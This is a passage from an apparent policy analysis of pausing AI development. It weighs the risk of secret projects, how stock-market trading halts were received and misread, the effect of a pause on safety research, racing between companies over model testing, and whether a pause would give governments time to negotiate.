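| Competitors would no longer have to match each other | Reasoning, and what companies and their staff say they want |
| Governments would have time to negotiate | Reasoning |

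A secret project would probably be slow, since it could not sell its models, recruit openly or gather many chips in one place. It would also have no outside testers, and the people willing to run it would be less cautious than those who obeyed the pause. A pause could therefore reduce the number of dangerous projects while making the remaining ones more dangerous. Finding them would require strong inspection powers. Some opponents of a pause fear a permanent global authority with those powers, or a war over a suspected data centre, more than continued development. Nobody has data on either danger. Arms-control treaties show that countries can accept inspections without a world government, but training runs are harder to count than missiles.

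The evidence on false alarms is thin but fairly direct. American exchanges kept halts after the needless one in 1997, which did little damage, while China dropped its rule after a week of heavy losses. This suggests that people forgive a false alarm more easily when it does little harm, which is a reason to make the first AI pause short.

People can also misread a halt. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2002), in *Circuit Breakers With Uncertainty About the Presence of Informed Agents*, ran laboratory markets in which participants did not know whether anyone had inside information. When nobody did, halts failed to restrain unjustified price moves, apparently because participants assumed that others did. In AI, competitors might similarly take an unexplained pause as a sign that the leading developer had discovered something powerful, and hurry to find it themselves. Publishing the reason for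 a pause would make this less likely.

Safety researchers learn a lot by testing new models and correcting what goes wrong. During a long pause, they could study only existing models. Opponents of a pause argue that researchers achieved little before 2020, when they had no capable general models to study. But very few people worked on the problem then, and today's models give researchers far more to study. A pause of two or three months would barely slow this research, while a pause of ten years might leave researchers studying models quite unlike the dangerous ones.

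The main argument that a pause would steady development is that it would relieve the competitive pressure to rush testing. Suppose two companies can each test their next model for three months or for two weeks. Each would prefer three months if the other did the same. But a company that takes three months while its competitor takes two weeks will lose customers, so both take two weeks. A rule that binds both would let them take the three months they prefer.

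Anthropic's offer to slow down if others did, and the letter in which employees asked for tools to pace development, suggest that many people in the industry see themselves in this position. But they have not had to give anything up yet, so their statements are weak evidence of how they would behave.

How much a rule reduces racing between companies depends on its design. Under a waiting period, a company that finishes its model a week earlier also ends its wait a week earlier, so it still has an advantage in finishing first. A uniform pause with a common restart date removes that advantage while it lasts, at least for the work it covers. Companies would still compete in whatever ways the rule allowed, such as buying chips or improving algorithms.

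Lifland wants a pause partly because it would give governments time to negotiate. The delays from a waiting period are too short to help much with a treaty. Two months is enough to test a model thoroughly, but negotiators would need a much longer pause, or a cap on research that slowed progress by a year or more. A short wait could still help them indirectly, because governments could negotiate more easily over a method that companies had already used. Lifland values Anthropic's 14 days partly as practice.
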